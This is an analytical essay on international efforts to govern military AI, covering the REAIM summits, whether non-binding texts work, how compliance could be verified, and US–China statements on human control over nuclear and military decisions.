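The United States revised its declaration in November 2023 and opened it to other governments. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47 about a week later. The endorsers held their first plenary meeting in Maryland in March 2024.

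That month, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from Scharre's think tank, CNAS, called the declaration a blueprint for "a growing consensus". Two years later the United States, which had written the declaration, declined to endorse a similar text. The second Trump administration had also voted against the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Because the declaration isn't binding, an administration that loses interest can stop promoting it without having to withdraw from a treaty or give notice.

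None of the texts created a body to check compliance, so it is hard to tell whether any of them has changed an army's policy. A government that tests its weapons more carefully after signing might have done so anyway. In the American case, existing policy largely shaped the declaration, because the Pentagon had adopted principles for military AI in 2020 and the declaration promoted similar ideas to other countries. Better evidence of the declaration's influence would be a state that had no such policy in 2023 and then wrote one that closely followed the declaration's measures.

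Britain's example shows that an endorsement can reveal little about a state's policy. Britain backed all four texts, yet Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, found that its new government was strengthening its commitment to military AI and still saw a need for safeguards. The texts may still have had some effect, since British policy might have been looser without them. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) had warned that the Blueprint would achieve little unless governments committed resources to carrying it out.

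### The dispute over legal force

Human rights experts immediately criticised the 2023 Call. They noted that it was not legally binding and did not address drones that could kill without human intervention or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*). The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want binding rules specifically on autonomous weapons, a question the Geneva review conference left open.

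Scharre and Lamberth doubt that legal form matters much, since states broke legal rules on gas and bombing in the world wars. By contrast, members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement begun in 1985, have controlled exports of materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, though no treaty obliges them to. Scharre and Lamberth also cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union held back from pursuing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement.

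These examples show that informal restraint is possible, but they do not show that law adds nothing. Australia Group members write the shared controls into national law, so exporters who ignore them can be prosecuted. The members also belong to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The arrangement works partly because binding law supports it, and military AI has much less of it. In their appendix, Scharre and Lamberth give only a qualified verdict on anti-satellite weapons.

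Supporters of binding rules would expect the American reversal. The refusal in A Coruña came less than 17 months after the US endorsement in Seoul. A treaty might have made the change slower and more visible, but it would not have ruled it out. The United States left its treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles after giving the six months' notice that each required, even though their legal force made leaving politically harder.

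The A Coruña summit also offers some support for Scharre and Lamberth. Some governments refused to endorse the Pathways because it was too concrete, which suggests that at least some of them expected even a non-binding endorsement to limit them, or expected critics to hold them to it. A binding version would probably have attracted even fewer states.

### Whether small steps led to larger ones

Scharre and Lamberth suggested that small steps could yield "larger successes down the road". REAIM has led to more diplomacy. The Dutch government set up a Global Commission at the first summit, and the Pathways cites the advice the commission published in September 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI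 in the Military Domain*, describe the UN discussions as a new forum for the subject. This forum is open to Russia and is closer to the UN route that China had recommended.

The commission's recommendations had less success than its meetings. According to RSIS, the Pathways include only two of the commission's five core recommendations, one on following law and ethics and one on national policies that keep people responsible. The summit left out the other three, which called for a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

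In the first version of its declaration, in February 2023, the United States asked states to keep human control over nuclear decisions. It dropped that recommendation from the November revision. The recommendation returned in 2024, when the endorsers of the Blueprint called it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to such decisions. The Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons.

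RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk. This reluctance explains their dislike of a binding agreement well, but it does not explain well why the Blueprint's milder sentence was dropped, since the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all accepted it. Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed the Pathways, whose wording is weaker than what they had already accepted in the Blueprint.

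The disappearance of this sentence counts against the hope that a principle will stay agreed once enough governments have endorsed it. It doesn't strictly refute path dependence, because Scharre and Lamberth said that successful agreements help later ones, and it isn't clear that the Call or the Blueprint restrained anybody.

Three summits also cannot show whether the process lost support because its texts became more demanding or because politics changed. A fourth could help, but RSIS saw no sign in February 2026 that there would be one. In June, however, Ndege (2026) reported in *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* that the subject was moving to Kenya. If a later American government endorsed a text as detailed as the Pathways, politics would look like the main obstacle, but if several administrations of both parties refused, the level of detail would look like the main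 obstacle instead.

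## Checking compliance: the report's four methods and the US–China nuclear statement

Under the REAIM texts, nobody was responsible for checking whether armies followed them. That matters little for advice on testing and training, but a state that gives up a useful weapon will want to know that its rivals have done the same. Scharre and Lamberth call verification critical to success, but they think AI makes it unusually hard.

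Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, mainly because two weapons can differ only in their software, like the smart and dumb bombs in the report. An army could install a new program on thousands of drones overnight, while a new missile force or enrichment plant takes years to build and is easy to spot by satellite.

Inspectors might not be able to verify compliance by reading the software either. An image-recognition program consists largely of numbers it learned from examples, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what a drone will attack. The owner also has good reason to keep inspectors out, since a rival who studies the program may learn how to fool it. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this trade-off between inspection and security as an important obstacle to arms control of any kind.

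### Inspections and physical limits

Inspections are the most direct of the four methods in the 2022 report. Outsiders would visit bases and factories and examine the software on particular weapons. They might approve one version, record its digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and check on the next visit that the installed software still matches. A state could cheat by installing the approved version before each visit and another one afterwards, or by keeping some of its drones somewhere else. Scharre and Lamberth therefore call inspections a weak solution unless states can deal with quick software updates.

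Lamberth and Scharre discuss two ways to guard against software changes. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever the software changes, or the manufacturer could build the permitted behaviour into a chip that nobody can rewrite. But an army that fixed a software fault just before a war would set off the alarm, and its rival might conclude that it was cheating. With the unchangeable chip, the army couldn't fix a weakness that an enemy discovered. Inspections would probably work best for weapons that are few, large and kept in known places, such as uncrewed bombers. They would work badly for small drones that soldiers carry in large numbers.

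States could limit the physical features of weapons instead of their software. They would agree on a maximum size, range or payload and let each other use any program they liked. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a ban on all small armed drones, which would cover even those steered by a person. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

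A serious drawback of physical limits is that they make the rule easier to check only because they also forbid weapons that nobody had complained about. Russia and Ukraine now use small armed drones in enormous numbers, most of them steered by people, and neither would give them all up to be rid of the autonomous ones. Small drones are also hard to find. A long-range missile needs a launcher that satellites can look for, but a quadcopter fits in a rucksack, and a soldier can arm a civilian model with a grenade. Physical limits would suit large uncrewed aircraft and submarines better than the small drones in the example.

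### Rules for autonomous ships

Compliance with rules on behaviour can be checked without access to the weapon. When an autonomous ship approaches a foreign destroyer, the destroyer's crew can watch the ship and record its movements on radar. States could agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other ships, and perhaps on how an armed one should signal that it is about to use force. Each navy could write its own software to follow the rules.

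Lamberth and Scharre developed this idea in 2023 into a proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement". Crewed ships and aircraft already have collision regulations, a code for unplanned encounters at sea and several US–China arrangements. States could extend these to uncrewed vessels or write new ones. Such rules are needed because a captain can radio a crewed ship that turns towards him and ask why, but an uncrewed ship may have nobody to answer, and he can't tell a software fault from jamming or an attack.

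A navy could still follow the rules for years and then load different software on the first day of a war, so the agreement would do little once fighting had started. Its purpose would be to prevent an accident from starting the fighting. Navies would also give up very little by agreeing to it, since most want to avoid accidental collisions anyway.

The two navies already have a forum to discuss it. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how their forces had followed the existing rules for air and sea encounters, according to the transcript of the Chinese defense ministry's monthly briefing, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). They also agreed on topics for 2027. The spokesman did not mention uncrewed vessels. At the same briefing, a reporter cited Taiwanese news of a plan to build 1,320 uncrewed attack boats by the end of 2031. An agreement between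 Washington and Beijing would not cover those boats, though they may operate in the waters where an accident would be most dangerous.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth gave it as their example of something an adversary probably could not observe. Foreign radar cannot show whether a program in a command bunker is advising a general or acting for him. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed on a principle in this area when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024.

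The White House announced that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the point, but the two governments signed no treaty or other document. The United States, Britain and France had already made related promises, in some cases with broader wording.

| Date | Who promised | What people would control |
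|---|---|---|
| 2022, defence AI policy | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" |
| August 2022, paper for a nuclear treaty conference | United States, Britain and France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | United States | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
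| November 2024, accounts of the Lima meeting | United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The most important difference is the word "informing", because a pledge that includes it at least covers the warning as well as the order. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had believed the system and his superiors had fired back, the Soviet Union would still have satisfied the Lima wording, because humans would have controlled the decision throughout.

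The same gap exists for software that gives advice. A program might sort the intelligence, estimate the enemy's intentions and present three options to a president who has ten minutes to choose. The president would still decide, but the program would have shaped most of what he knew. The statement doesn't require anyone to test such a program, limit what it may recommend or keep an independent source of information.

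Delegation is harder still. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders, although accounts generally say that a few officers in a bunker remained part of the process. If a government replaced those officers with software and its leader switched the system on during a crisis, he could claim that he had made the decision himself, in advance. The same problem arises when an officer draws a box on a map and lets a drone choose the tanks, but far more is at stake with nuclear weapons.

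### Was the promise cheap?

The statement meets most of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria but fails almost completely on verification. Only two countries had to agree to it, and its central rule is easy to remember, although it is unclear exactly what counts as "control". Neither side gave up much, because leaders have few reasons to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. Perimeter shows that such a machine has a little military value, since a government that fears a surprise attack may want retaliation to be certain. But nothing suggests that either Washington or Beijing was about to let a machine make the decision.

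States can agree without verification, but the Lima statement doesn't show that such an agreement restrains them. Neither government is known to have cancelled or changed anything because of it. Most likely, each side was promising to keep doing what it wanted to do anyway.

There is some evidence that the promise required China to give something up. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge, and China did not do so until November, in narrower words. It might have acted sooner if it had nothing to give up. But the delay may have had more to do with China's dislike of discussing its nuclear forces than with any interest in automating them. The statement could also be useful to a future leader whose generals propose more automation, and who could point to a public commitment.

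A better test would be a rule that made states give up something useful. A limit on AI in early warning, for example, could deprive them of faster analysis of satellite and radar data. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems came closer to such a rule. No nuclear-armed state supported it, including the United States, Britain and France, which had already promised human control over much the same activities. These three seem to have objected more to other countries' involvement than to the principle of human control, which would be a bad sign for attempts to inspect these systems.

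### Trump and Xi in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing, then in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The quoted passages don't mention weapons or armed forces, and they don't define "incident".

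Analysts disagreed about how much to expect. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI's competitive uses too highly to take "aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement, but they wanted the two governments to make a habit of talking. Unofficial exchanges also continued. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of military AI, which is the kind of contact Scharre and Lamberth had recommended.

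The day after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a bigger claim. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

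The broadest of these rules might require a warship to switch off a gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than its crew can react. The narrowest would permit almost anything, because a general who orders an offensive is a human involved in launching it, whatever his drones do afterwards. If the presidents agreed on one of these rules, outsiders can't tell which. The understanding is worse than the Lima statement by Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, because it would cover weapons that are more useful, its rule is vaguer, and it is no easier to check.

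China has not clearly confirmed it. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about military decisions. A week later, a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry whether, after Shenzhen, it would welcome a visit from the American defence secretary. The spokesman promised to carry out the presidents' "important consensus" (重要共识) but did not mention AI.

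None of this contradicts Bessent, because leaders can agree on things that their governments leave out of a summary. But neither government appears to have published a text, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither had explained how the understanding would work. Euronews, in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), reported that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation. He could oppose rules for companies and accept one for armies without contradicting himself, but his remark is another reason to wait for a written text. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

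Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a declaration on peace. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms control commitments. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such agreements, welcomed the leaders' statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." Xinhua's summary of the declaration, in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), lists nuclear risk but not AI. The dialogue, if it takes place, would be a natural place to discuss early-warning software, and it would include Russia, which took no part in the Lima statement.

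### Limits on chips

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, is physical, so inspectors can count it. They could check who owns large numbers of advanced chips and, with more access, what those chips are being used for. Someone could evade a limit by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad or stealing a finished model. Lamberth and Scharre argue that a system that missed some violations would still be useful, because a few smuggled boxes of chips aren't enough to train the largest models.

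The method suits limits on the most powerful general models much better than limits on particular weapons. A trained model needs far less compute to run than it took to train, and it can spread quickly, as Meta's LLaMA did after someone leaked it in 2023. The compute needed for training also falls over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite research on an image-recognition test for which the compute needed to reach a given score halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a reduction of about 4,000-fold over the period. Chip limits would therefore do little to restrict a drone that recognises tanks, and even less to restrict a program in a nuclear command centre, which a state could probably run on chips it already owns.

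In October 2022, the month of Scharre and Lamberth's report, the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. The rules also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. The 2023 article supported this approach if Japan and the Netherlands joined in, since the three countries together controlled 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. It also called for better tracking of chips and for rules to stop banned customers from renting them through cloud companies. But it also argued for keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology, which is hard to do while refusing to sell it to them.

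Washington has since relaxed part of the policy. The 2022 rules blocked Nvidia's H100, but by November 2026 Chinese buyers could get a licence for its improved successor, the H200. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese firms had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's warning that export controls can push a rival towards self-sufficiency, although China was trying to build a chip industry long before 2022. Bessent thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", but he also complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so the controls have not prevented China from developing advanced AI.

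Other parts of the policy have become stricter. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved against Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, much as the 2023 article had advised. A reporter in Beijing described a rule that requires licences for exports to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The Chinese spokesman called it "economic coercion" and said it ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries" (China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026)). Three days later, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, but Beijing may not separate the two so easily. Export controls are also a one-sided way to limit AI, because neither country has agreed to limit its own.

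Lamberth and Scharre cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for using chips to check compliance with a mutual agreement on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the owner would keep enough information about every run for inspectors to confirm that the records matched. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. The scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

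Locating a chip would be simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within four milliseconds of sending the request, the chip must be within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed requiring some form of location check for exported AI chips.

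In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in one of its chips, and the company denied that there were any. Beijing is unlikely to trust a monitoring device that an American company designed under American law. It might accept one that engineers from both countries had built and tested together, but they would also have to fit it to Chinese-made chips, and the two governments would have to agree to that first.
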